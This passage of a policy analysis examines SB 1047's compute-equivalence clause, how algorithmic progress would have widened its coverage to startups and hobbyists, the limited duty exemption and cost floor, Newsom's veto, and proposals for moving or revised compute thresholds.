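Most of the estimates above postdate the fight over SB 1047, but the bill's opponents had already noticed that its coverage would widen. Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the point most clearly in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He argued that a law tied to a fixed FLOP count "or equivalent" would soon cover far more than the largest models, because better algorithms would let developers match a 10^26 FLOP model with much less compute, and that the burden would then fall on startups and small developers.

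Midha was right that an "or equivalent" clause widens coverage as algorithms improve, but a plain FLOP count has the opposite effect, because better algorithms let a capable model stay under it. His interview appeared on June 19, 2024, two weeks after the Assembly's amendments had removed the equivalence clause. When his interviewer brought up the new $100 million floor, Midha objected instead that nobody could say which expenses count as training costs. Other opponents also criticized a different version of the bill from the one the legislature was considering, so the date of each criticism matters.

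### A burden that nobody voted for

Wiener presented the bill as a law for a few companies. In an open letter, which Brian Chau quotes in From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, a polemic against the bill, Wiener said he wanted startups to keep innovating freely, with safety duties only for "large and well-resourced developers" of very capable frontier models. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, similarly said in a debate on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that the aim was to target very dangerous models and let the rest of the field flourish.

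In the week the bill was introduced, the policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that its definition covered any model with the same performance "regardless of the compute budget required" to make it, and so reached startups as well as large corporations. Open-source developers would be among the first covered, because they compete on efficiency. His example was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2022. By early 2024, he wrote, a new open model was matching or beating it almost every week with a small fraction of the parameters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much training compute as a large one, but later measurements of training compute also support his point.

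The objection is fundamentally about consent. A legislator voting in 2024 could weigh the safety benefits against the costs to a few rich laboratories. If the clause reached university groups in 2028, nobody would have weighed the costs to them, and exempting them would require another law. Tax law has a similar problem when income brackets are fixed in dollars, because inflation raises pay and moves people into higher brackets without any vote to raise their taxes. Some legislatures prevent this by indexing the brackets to inflation. The drafters of SB 1047 evidently knew the technique, because in June they indexed the bill's $100 million floor to inflation.

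A senator who relied on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis would not have learned that the level was fixed, because its summary of the definition left out the year. This weakens the defence that the Senate voted for the words "in 2024" and that anyone could have worked out what they implied, though both points are true. The widening also goes beyond Wiener's stated aim. His sentence describes rich developers and frontier models, and a university group that matches a 2024 model in 2028 fits neither description. Someone who wants to defend the widening has to argue from what the models can do.

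The widening could bind only people who trained models from scratch, though, and not hobbyists in the usual sense. Throughout the spring, someone who downloaded an open-weight model and adapted it at home was outside the developer's duties. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* in reply to people who feared for individuals and small startups tinkering with open models. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group that opposed the bill, also recognized the difference, complaining in April that the bill gave derivative models "special treatment", which would leave fewer upstarts training models of their own. How many academics or small companies would have trained models from scratch at the reference level is a factual question.

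Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, wrote to the bill's authors on April 29 out of concern for open-source developers and academics. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he warned that the definition could cover many open-source models "that pose minimal risk" and that researchers would avoid promising work for fear of triggering the law. He did not explain how low-risk models would come to fall under a definition built around 10^26 FLOP, but falling training costs would bring them under it.

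His worry holds up best for small developers who publish their weights. Under the spring drafts, a developer whose model matched the reference model had to take account of what others might do with it after modifying it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard shows how small such a modification can be. The makers of Dolphin fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the resulting model gave quite different answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang. Unlike a large company, a university group mostly can't employ people to think about such changes. If small developers stopped publishing for this reason, hobbyists would have fewer models to adapt, even though the bill put no duties on them.

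### When training cost drops out of the test

A compute threshold is also a rough test of whether a developer can afford to comply. In Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars. Any company that can pay that can also pay for lawyers and testers. The equivalence clause removes this assurance because it covers models based on their performance, whatever they cost to train.

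In defending the bill, Alexander guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training a model at the level then expected of GPT-5, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars. One percent of a $100 million run is $1 million. But if the compute needed to match the reference fell sixfold a year, the smallest covered run would cost about $1.25 million after two years, and the same $1 million of testing would equal 80 percent of the training cost. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar objection, that supporters called the burden trivial for the companies affected while assuming that those companies would always be large.

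The arithmetic assumes that every developer pays for full testing, but under the spring text most followers would not have needed to. The limited duty exemption let a developer argue before training that its model would be weaker than one already known to be harmless. That required some analysis and a signed certificate, which a small company could probably manage. But the exemption depended on a stronger model having already qualified. If models at the 2024 level turned out to have hazardous capabilities, no such comparison would have been available, and a developer spending $1.25 million would have owed the same safeguards as one spending $100 million. Critics see that as an impossible burden, while supporters of the clause would say that a dangerous model needs safeguards whoever trains it.

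Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, went further and treated the loss of the cost test as the purpose. As a supporter of the bill paraphrased him that spring, he called the clause anticompetitive because it kept companies with smaller models of similar performance from having lower compliance costs than the big firms. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) likewise argued that a "vague and expansive" performance standard would entrench a few giants. The charge about motive has little support. Alexander noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI and the other large laboratories had taken no position on the bill, and a legislator worried about dangerous abilities would have had good reason to write the same clause. The charge about effect is stronger, because a compliance cost that does not shrink with the size of the company weighs more on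 small ones, whatever the motive.

Chilson's case became harder to follow in June, after the cost floor had replaced the clause. He was the first signatory of a coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). The signatories called it "nonsensical" that one company would face regulation "in perpetuity" for a model above the threshold, while a competitor who trained a model six months later might escape altogether because compute had become cheaper.

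Six months is too short a wait in most cases. If performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, the market price of a given run falls by about 18 percent in half a year, so a rival could escape by waiting that long only if the first run had cost less than about $122 million. For a $155 million run, the wait would be about 13 months. Still, the letter is right that a cost floor can exempt a later, cheaper rival, and this objection is the reverse of the earlier complaint. Chilson reportedly thought the equivalence clause unfair to the rival because it would owe the same duties as the first company, while he and his co-signatories thought the floor unfair to the first company. A critic can consistently hold both views only by rejecting rules aimed at models altogether. The signatories came close to that when they asked Wiener to make substantial changes or withdraw the bill.

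### Whether a small developer could know in advance

Critics also said that nobody could tell whom the clause covered. Ball found the February text "baffling" because it mentioned an undefined "relevant threshold", and he thought a regulator might stretch the wording to cover all general-purpose models. The drafters removed that criterion in March. Chau, writing after the Senate vote in May, described a test that a model could meet on "any of multiple unspecified benchmarks". The bill did not name any benchmarks, but by then it compared general performance, so one high score in a narrow subject would not have been enough.

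Even so, a small developer could have found it hard to judge whether its model was covered. Suppose it planned a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the reference date. The smallest covered run would be about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the compute needed fell sixfold a year, and about 3.9 × 10^23 if it fell sixteenfold, so the planned run would be covered only on the second estimate. The text also didn't make clear whether the reference was a good 10^26 FLOP model or any 10^26 FLOP model. If it was any model, one badly trained model could have lowered the threshold for everybody. Large companies employ people to answer such questions, but a startup would probably have had to pay for outside advice or assume its run was covered.

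Ball weakened this objection himself when he accepted in Hyperdimensional that developers can forecast a planned model's benchmark performance "with reasonable certainty", which is all that the equivalence clause required them to forecast. He thought they could not foresee every specific capability, but that matters less for whether a developer owed duties than for whether it could claim the exemption from them. A small developer could also have looked up the scores of models of similar size. Alexander answered that companies already compare their models on a shared set of benchmarks, that officials would issue guidance for doubtful cases, and that any single named test would be too easy to fake. This is a reasonable account of how vague statutes work, though asking officials for guidance suits companies that have lawyers.

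Some of the fear was about prison. Ball wrote that a developer who certified a model as safe and turned out to be wrong would be guilty of a felony, because the certification was made under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a knowing falsehood. a16z (2024), in a letter to Wiener that strongly objected to the perjury provisions, agreed that California law requires willfulness and knowledge of the facts. An honest but mistaken forecast would not have met that standard.

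### Old abilities and permanent duties

Critics also complained that the clause would keep treating an ability as exceptional after it had become ordinary. In their letter, a16z's lawyers cited 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would apply to today's smartphones, and Midha's interviewer claimed that SB 1047 would have regulated an Apple Macintosh G4 as a national security threat.

The comparison with the G4 confuses speed with quantity. The export rules limited how many operations a machine could perform each second, while SB 1047 counted all the operations used to train one model. According to the a16z letter, the iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26. The history still illustrates how a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The equivalence clause fixed a level of performance, much as the export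 rules fixed a speed, and better algorithms would have let ordinary developers reach that level.

The spring text also gave no relief to models with ordinary capabilities, because its test for hazardous capability ignored the help people could already get from older covered models. A developer could release a model no more useful to a terrorist than several already in circulation and still fail the test. This is the best evidence for the critics' complaint because it rests on the bill's wording and requires no forecast.

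Alexander accepted that the law's numbers would become outdated. He wrote that in thirty years a 10^26 FLOP run might be within reach of an academic consortium or a "scrappy startup", and he hoped that legislators would update the law by then, as California has done with a minimum wage that began at $0.15 an hour. Thirty years is plausible for the compute test. If performance per dollar kept improving at 49 percent a year, a run that costs $100 million today would take about 23 years to fall to $10,000. But as he explained earlier in the post, the law also covered equally capable models trained with less compute. If the compute needed also fell sixfold annually, the cost of training such a model would reach $10,000 in about four years, and few legislatures revise a technical definition that quickly unless they are forced to.

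### Complaints that outlived the clause

In its letter of August 2, 2024, a16z's main complaint about coverage was the bill's "arbitrary and shifting thresholds". The phrase fits the equivalence clause well, but that clause had been removed two months earlier. The letter criticized the amended text, which set a $100 million floor and a separate figure for fine-tuning, and allowed the Frontier Model Division to revise the definition from 2027.

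Their evidence does not show much. They wrote that at least three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4), and they predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and these three were trained from scratch. They also argued that early-stage startups routinely exceed $100 million, citing companies that had raised more than that from investors. Raising that much does not mean spending it on compute for one model, and a company that does spend it has passed the means test described above. Their objection to the revision power was stronger, because they found no criteria in the draft to guide it. The final bill partly addressed this by listing factors for a state agency to weigh and keeping the $100 million floor in the statute,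 where the agency could not change it.

Heritage's author acknowledged that the amendments had removed the performance standard but still called them insufficient. Howard also kept opposing the bill, but for a different reason. In April he had called the definition overly broad. On June 17 he argued that the bill as written would cover hardly any large models, because a base model only predicts missing words and so does not "influence physical or virtual environments", as the bill's definition of an AI model required. He added that a reading broad enough to include base models would block all large open-source releases. He later noted that, according to the Assembly's privacy committee, the definition had been meant for systems. He wanted the legislature to regulate deployed systems and leave the release of models alone. His proposal would still have covered systems whose component models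 together exceeded a compute threshold, but it had no test of equivalent performance, so algorithmic progress alone would not have widened its coverage.

Ball's main objection was also separate from the widening. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, he argued that society does not regulate general-purpose technologies such as electricity or computing through one central agency, and that existing agencies should each deal with AI in their own areas. A perfectly targeted definition would not have won him over. For most of these critics, the widening was a good argument against a bill they opposed anyway. That does not make the argument wrong, but it means their continued opposition after June is weak evidence of how serious the widening was.

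### A supporter who would have kept only the 10^26 figure

The objection of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is stronger evidence against the clause because he thought the bill good overall and still advised removing it. He proposed that the bill cover a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP. He argued that a single number would be simpler and cause less fear and doubt among developers. He also distrusted benchmarks, since developers can raise many scores without improving general capability much, and he did not want regulators or courts deciding which scores matched. If the legislature kept the clause, he wanted it to define the reference as the best performance anyone could get from 10^26 FLOP with 2024 methods, which would have removed the ambiguity about badly trained models.

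His third reason is that a pure compute threshold keeps covered models expensive, because the compute a dollar buys grows more predictably and considerably more slowly than algorithmic efficiency. The estimates in the previous section support both claims. Starting from $100 million, the cost of a run at a plain 10^26 threshold falls only by *h*, the yearly improvement in compute per dollar. Under the dated clause, the cost of the smallest covered run also falls by *g*, as the compute needed to match the reference shrinks.

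With *h* at 1.49 and *g* at 6, the plain threshold covers runs costing $30 million or more after three years, while the clause covers runs costing as little as about $140,000. The plain threshold's reach is also much easier to predict, so a legislator who chooses it knows roughly which companies it will bind in three years. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for *h* puts the plain threshold between $22 million and $40 million by then, while values of *g* between 3 and 16 put the clause anywhere from $1.1 million to about $7,400.

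The coverage of a plain threshold does widen, but slowly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection in which the cost of a training run falls from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. It also reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 on just under 10^26 operations by early 2025 for a few tens of millions of dollars. If that is correct, the cost of a run at the threshold had already dropped well below $100 million, and Greenblatt's guarantee is weaker than the trend suggests, although tens of millions is still far beyond a university group's budget.

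Greenblatt acknowledged that the plain threshold he proposed would miss a model with hazardous capabilities if better algorithms let somebody build it at 10^25 FLOP, and he judged that a reasonable trade-off. In June the Assembly removed the clause, but it also added the $100 million floor, which he had not asked for and which lets more capable models escape coverage as compute gets cheaper. Mowshowitz, who like Greenblatt wanted the bill to pass, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the new definition "severely weakens" the bill.

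## The case that widening coverage is the purpose

Mowshowitz's complaint about the June amendments makes sense only if steady widening is a good thing. He thought the spring version of the bill grew stronger with time, while the new version would grow weaker. He expected the weakening to begin within the year, because the market price of a 10^26 FLOP run seemed about to drop below $100 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had roughly estimated the price at $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips.

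His view rests on compute being only a proxy for dangerous ability. Mowshowitz called 10^26 FLOP the best available approximation for a model likely to have sufficiently advanced abilities, and an approximation needs correcting when it becomes less accurate. On this view, the law should still cover dangerous models when they take less compute to train, just as laws on explosives still apply when explosives get cheaper to make.

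He also addressed the version of the overbreadth objection that was hardest for his position. He imagined that by 2027 much smaller models would perform at the level people expected of GPT-5 when he wrote, so the clause would apply to many more companies, and perhaps none of them could honestly claim an exemption. He still did not think the definition was too broad, because training with only 10^25 FLOP would not make those models any less capable. He thought small developers would not reach that level for years, and that the state could fairly require some reports from one that did so from scratch.

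On this view, the comparison with inflation and tax brackets fails. Inflation can push a worker into a higher bracket without making her richer, but a developer who reaches the reference level has built something more capable than the same money would have bought in 2024, and the legislature wanted to regulate capability. This answers only part of the consent objection, since the senators still had not weighed the cost to a university.

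Alexander made a related argument in Astral Codex Ten against a threshold that rises automatically as compute grows. If models become unsafe at 10^30 FLOP, such a threshold will eventually pass 10^30, and the law will then exempt unsafe models. He preferred a fixed threshold that legislators could raise once experience had shown that, say, 10^28 FLOP models were safe. His example also points to a weakness in the case for widening, because it puts the danger at ten thousand times the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If that is anywhere near right, the bill's threshold marks the point where caution begins, and a model that matches it may be harmless.

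The bill's sponsors thought of the level in much the same way. Their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that existing models lacked the extreme abilities the bill addressed, but that models in the next couple of years might have them. The sponsors said very little about the equivalence clause itself. When Wiener presented the bill to a Senate committee on April 23, he described its subject as models above 10^26 FLOP "or a system of similar capability, which will cost over $100 million to train", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). The campaign page also mentioned "other models with similar capabilities" and put the price of all of them above $100 million. Neither passage mentions that equivalent models would get cheaper.

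These remarks show that the sponsors cared more about what models could do than about compute. They are poor evidence that anyone planned for coverage to widen, and the senators who voted may not have thought about it. At the same hearing Senator Scott Wilk admitted that much of the subject was "over our heads", and he supported the bill because he would rather err on the side of safety. The claim that widening was the purpose is therefore best read as a defence of the effect the clause would have had, whether or not anyone intended it.

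### The exemption, step by step

Mowshowitz relied on the limited duty exemption to keep wide coverage from burdening many developers. He thought the spring version handled false alarms very well, because a developer whose model was less capable than the best models known to be harmless only had to point that out.

Under the California Legislature's April 16 text, a developer could claim the exemption before training if the planned model would have "lower performance on all benchmarks" relevant to the definition of a covered model and no greater general capability than a comparison model. The comparison model had to be either a model outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that already had an exemption.

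Developers brought in by the equivalence clause could rarely have qualified for an exemption by comparing their models with ones outside the bill. The clause covered models that would perform at least about as well as the 2024 reference, and models outside the bill mostly performed worse. A model that beats the reference cannot score below one that falls short of it. Comparison with an uncovered model could help the developer of a large but inefficient or narrow model, but Greenblatt expected such cases to be rare. Small developers would therefore have depended almost entirely on comparison with another developer's exempt model.

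Suppose the April text had become law and stayed unchanged until 2029, and nobody had found a hazardous capability in any model. A laboratory plans a frontier training run. No exempt model is stronger than the planned one, so the laboratory can't claim the exemption by comparison. Before training, it secures the model's weights, makes sure it can shut the model down, and writes a safety protocol. The protocol has to name the tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability, and explain how the testing allows for later fine-tuning by outside experts. The laboratory trains the model, runs the tests, finds nothing, and certifies its reasons to the Frontier Model Division. Its remaining duties then end, and it may publish the weights.

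A start-up two years behind the leading developers plans a model about as good as the best models of 2027. It forecasts the model's benchmark scores, finds an exempt model that should score higher on every benchmark, considers official guidance, and certifies the comparison under penalty of perjury. It can then train and release the model with no shutdown capability, no protocol and no tests for hazardous capability. If the model turns out stronger than forecast, the start-up can rely on the rule on good-faith errors.

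A hobbyist five years behind trains a model from scratch that matches the 2024 reference. At the rates discussed earlier, the run might cost $56,000 if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or about $1,750 if it falls sixfold. The hobbyist files the same certificate as the start-up, but with a much safer margin, because the hobbyist can choose from five years of stronger exempt models.

Greenblatt expected perhaps three organisations to be doing the full work at any time, with everyone else claiming the exemption by comparison. If so, the clause's coverage would widen every year, but the heavy duties would stay with the developers of the strongest models. Every developer above the fixed 2024 level would have to file a certificate, but only those with a model stronger than any that had already passed its tests would have to do more, and that threshold would rise each time a stronger model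 passed.

### The same developers when the models are dangerous

Suppose tests show that models at the 2024 level are hazardous, for example because they give real help in making a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Then no model at that level or above can honestly qualify, so there is nothing to compare a new model with.

The laboratory carries on much as before, keeping its safeguards in place and selling access through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse. The start-up may sell access too, but it now has all the same duties as the laboratory. Its security measures must account for "advanced persistent threats", which the April text defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, and a senior officer must certify compliance each year. The start-up probably can't publish the weights, since users could remove the safeguards.

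The hobbyist, with a budget of a few thousand dollars, would owe the same duties but could not credibly promise to keep a well-resourced attacker out of a home computer. In practice, the hobbyist would have to train something weaker or stop. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data would not reliably solve the problem, because a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after experts had fine-tuned the model. Mowshowitz argued that anyone whose safety plan relied on the model never having seen some compact set of data needed a new plan.

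Defenders accepted these results. Alexander conceded that the bill would eventually stop companies from publishing the most capable models, but doubted that even the keenest opponents of AI regulation wanted a provably dangerous model in circulation. He added that if intelligence agencies and power companies had better AI by then, an open model might no longer be capable of the harms in the bill, and its developer could publish it. Greenblatt thought that barring the release of hazardous models was a reasonable trade-off, though not a clear-cut one, and he wanted a higher threshold for "hazardous".

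The scheme works best when test results are mixed. If tests find hazards only in models above the 2026 level, the start-up with its 2027-level model owes the full duties, while the hobbyist only has to submit a form. The burden then depends on what the model can do, regardless of what its developer spent, which is what people who see widening as the purpose want.

### Where the exemption could have failed

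None of this works until somebody obtains an exemption for a strong model. The exemption was optional from April 16, and the companies best placed to obtain one had mixed reasons to try. Certifying that a model could not be dangerous even after others modify it greatly benefits a company that publishes its weights, but does little for a laboratory that sells access through its own servers and would keep its safeguards anyway. Followers might therefore have depended on a few open-weight developers, such as Meta, to do the testing and take the legal risk.

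The standard was also high, because the developer had to rule out a model even coming close to a hazardous capability. Mowshowitz believed he could have given reasonable assurance for every model publicly available that spring, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. He also wanted the baseline for hazardous capability changed, and the Assembly changed it in June.

Followers also needed to know which models were exempt. According to the legislative digest at the head of the April text, the Frontier Model Division would publish summaries of annual compliance reports, but exempt developers did not have to file the reports. A start-up might therefore have had to learn of an exemption from the company that held it, possibly a competitor.

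Greenblatt raised a harder question, which he left open, about what happens when one company claims an exemption, a second claims one because its model is weaker, and a court later strikes down the first. The 30-day window for reporting good-faith errors would probably have closed long before the court ruled. Wiener told the committee on April 23 that new amendments had clarified how good-faith errors interact with "unreasonable reliance" on an exemption. That suggests some protection for a developer who had relied on one reasonably, though the certificates of hundreds of small developers could still have depended on one company's tests.

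The benchmark condition is the most technical weakness and perhaps the most serious for start-ups. Mowshowitz said he would have called the equivalence clause too broad if a single high score had been enough to trigger it. But a single high score was enough to lose the exemption, because a model had to be worse on all the relevant benchmarks to qualify.

A developer could fail the condition by chance. If it is 95 percent sure that its model will score lower on each of ten benchmarks, and the results are independent, the chance that it scores lower on all ten is only about 60 percent. Real scores tend to move together, which improves the odds, and a developer several years behind would have a much wider margin. But a start-up whose model is excellent at programming, for example, and mediocre elsewhere could be two years behind overall and still fail. It would then have to take the laboratory's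 route, with full precautions before training and tests afterwards. Greenblatt suggested relaxing the "all benchmarks" wording for a similar reason, since the text named no benchmarks and nobody could tell how noisy the comparison would be.

The condition could also exempt a dangerous model. Benchmarks of general performance are poor evidence of what a model trained mainly on virology, for instance, can do. Such a model might score below an exempt model on every test in common use and still have a dangerous ability. Its developer would then compare the scores accurately and still certify something false about the danger.

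The hobbyist could easily complete the form itself, which requires predicting that a model will be worse than one several years newer. The Division could also charge fees, which Mowshowitz was willing to waive for small enough businesses. It would be harder for the hobbyist to know that a California law about frontier models applies to a $1,750 project, because the answer depends on benchmark comparisons with a model from 2024. Many people would never find out, and the word "perjury" would frighten off some who did before they learned how easy the certificate was.

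The defence is therefore strong for the ordinary follower but weak for the specialist, and all of it depends on a supply of exempt models. Greenblatt said he would have turned against the bill if he had thought people could successfully challenge exemptions even when developers could rule out hazardous capabilities fairly well.

### The clause without the exemption

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. To explain why, its staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce in *SB 1047* (2024). The Chamber said that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they could not know whether a model was harmless before training it, and could not train it without knowing. This was a misreading, because the exemption was by then optional, and a developer who could not claim it in advance could train the model under the bill's safeguards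 and test it afterwards.

The staff's other reason is central to the disagreement. They wrote that the bill assumed advanced models to be inherently risky above a certain compute threshold, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them. But if compute is a proxy for danger, exemptions make sense, because a test of the danger itself should override the proxy. The staff didn't fully accept their own premise. In the same analysis, they said that a 10^25 FLOP model might one day be capable of critical harm, and that 10^26 FLOP models might turn out to be completely harmless.

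If the equivalence clause had still been in the bill, it would have become very hard to defend. In the world where every model is harmless, the hobbyist of 2029 would have no certificate to file, and so would need security measures, a shutdown capability, a written protocol and a risk assessment for a model that may have cost $1,750 to train. From 2028, under the committee's amendments, the hobbyist would also have to pay an accredited outside auditor before release. The start-up would have the same obligations. Greenblatt regretted the removal of the certificate even with the floor in place, because it raised the cost of compliance without, as far as he could tell, improving safety.

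The critics' complaint and the defenders' answer therefore apply to two different laws. If the law has a working exemption, wider coverage only requires developers of harmless models to file a form. Otherwise, they must meet every requirement the bill places on frontier laboratories, and the argument that similar models should be treated alike does not justify this when all of those models are safe.

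Mowshowitz's own reasoning suggests that losing the clause may have mattered little at first. In June he said he hoped the change would make little difference in practice, since a developer spending less than $100 million would usually be behind someone with an exemption and would have saved only some paperwork. Greenblatt went further, arguing that if money converts into ability at all efficiently, the first hazardous model should be expensive, and governments will have had time to respond before $100 million buys another. He thought the cost floor would be a serious problem only if hazardous models arrived very soon or after a sudden leap in efficiency, and he considered both unlikely. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that legislators use the time, whereas the clause would have worked without further action from them.

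### Lowering the threshold on purpose

Some researchers want compute limits to reach smaller runs as methods improve, for reasons unrelated to SB 1047. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) asks what could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI development if they ever decide to. The paper's model is an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025.

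Under that agreement, as Barnett describes it, states would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and let other countries verify compliance. They would also restrict research that undermines the limit, such as work on making general-purpose models more capable. People could keep using existing models.

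Barnett argues that if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the limit, governments must lower the limit. The paper's broad definition of such models covers those that could cause large-scale harm directly, those that could substantially help to build a directly harmful model, and those that somebody could modify into either. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make people forget a better method.

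The limit has to follow the curve C(*t*) from earlier to hold capability below a fixed level while the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* a year. The equivalence clause would have done this automatically. Regulators who lower a number once a year would always be late. If *g* is 6, a developer at the end of the year can train a model that would have needed six times the permitted compute at the start. A lower number is also cruder, because it covers every run of that size, including badly trained models far below the reference. But a developer can check a run against a number without asking anyone about benchmarks.

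Barnett's strongest reason for acting before training is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. Once someone has released a dangerous model, nobody can reliably get it back, and even a developer who deletes its own copies can't prove that none remain. So a duty that begins after release comes too late, whatever the size of the company.

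This supports widening only in part. Barnett's argument applies to models that are catastrophically dangerous, whereas California's reference level was a precaution. The paper also says that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into risk, which counts against any clause that compares scores. And the agreement restricts research because the limit could not hold for long without such restrictions. Barnett thinks governments would probably need them to restrain AI for more than a few months. Under a state bill that left research unrestricted, algorithmic progress would have continued at full speed until a single consumer graphics chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, the point at which Barnett thinks control through compute probably becomes infeasible.

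### The veto

The best-known statement that small models can be as dangerous as large ones is in Governor Newsom's (2024) message vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models", he wrote, might prove as dangerous or more so. He described the central question as whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks.

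Taken by itself, that is an argument for the provision the Assembly removed in June. The objection also fits the enrolled bill, with its cost floor, better than it would have fit the spring version.

Newsom probably would not have signed the spring version, though. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or relied on sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on how a system is used, whereas an equivalence clause would have extended duties on development to more companies. He also worried that the bill would curtail innovation, and a wider law was unlikely to ease that worry.

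Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, called a focus on use "the path of madness". He argued that if developers build dangerous systems unsafely, a rule about what people may do with them cannot be enforced against the users, let alone the systems. His argument is persuasive for a model that anyone can download, but less so for one that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can refuse requests and close accounts.

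The equivalence clause would not have filled the gap that Newsom raised with the word "specialized," because the clause judged coverage by general performance. The spring version, too, would not have required anyone to test a small model built only for chemistry.

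## The case for a threshold that moves or is revised

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group agreed that training compute has advantages, since there are fairly authoritative ways to count it and data-centre operators may be able to check it. But they advised against using it alone, partly because rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency might force regulators to update a compute threshold "very frequently", and because developers had begun to shift compute from training models to running them.

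That advice fits a third view. People who hold it agree with critics that a fixed performance level ends up covering developers whom nobody meant to cover, and with defenders that a fixed amount of compute yields more ability every year. Since neither kind of level lasts, they want a threshold that follows the frontier automatically or one that officials reset on a schedule.

### Why the largest developers get there first

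Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the clearest reason for watching the frontier. They start from the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training a program to label ImageNet photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Cheaper training has what they call an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which everyone can reach a higher level with the money they already spend. In the notation used earlier, each year the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of *g* × *h*, and a fixed budget buys *g* × *h* times as much effective compute. If *g* is 6 and *h* is 1.49, that factor is about 9.

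Pilz and colleagues then imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model passes some level of performance. Companies with the largest budgets get it first, followed by firms with moderate budgets and eventually by academics and hobbyists. By then the largest companies usually have newer capabilities that nobody else has. They assume that each group's spending stays constant, which understates the gap, because the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than the others.

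A dated equivalence clause follows the access effect by covering each group as it reaches Capability X. A frontier-relative threshold, which rises with the frontier, follows the performance effect by covering whoever may be about to discover Capability Y. Pilz and colleagues think the largest developers deserve particular scrutiny because most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in their models, before anyone knows how dangerous those abilities are.

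An ability doesn't become safe just because it has spread. They treat the time between discovery and wide access as time for governments to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or using the leading developers' stronger models for defence. If defence turns out to be infeasible, they think governments may have to restrict development itself, perhaps with moratoria on particular areas of research. A frontier-relative threshold therefore needs other policies to deal with the models it stops covering.

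The argument is also weaker if extra compute at some point stops adding useful ability. Followers would then catch up with the leaders, and a rule aimed only at the leaders would treat equally capable models differently. Another weakness is that some dangerous abilities may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. No general threshold of the kinds discussed here would have covered it.

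### Whether a threshold should go up or down

People who agree that a threshold should be updated can want opposite things. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, examine the reasons for moving one. They want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter to select models for notification and testing, and they would let developers drop precautions that testing shows to be unnecessary.

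Heim and Koessler's most important reason for revising a threshold is that regulators set it while unsure which models are dangerous, and learn more later. If models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, regulators should raise it. Heim and Koessler therefore expect a precautionary threshold to rise over time.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency give regulators reasons both to lower a threshold and to raise it. To keep covering the same level of capability, the threshold would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. But better algorithms also let start-ups and academics build models at that level, and the cost of regulating them is a reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible dilemma and do not settle it. They do say that the threshold would not need to fall faster than algorithms improve, because a given capability may become less risky if society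 adapts, if defensive uses of AI outweigh offensive ones, or if fewer people want to do harm.

Cheaper hardware is a simpler case, because it changes only who can afford a training run. Regulators who raise the threshold because chips have become cheaper accept more risk to save small developers and themselves some work.

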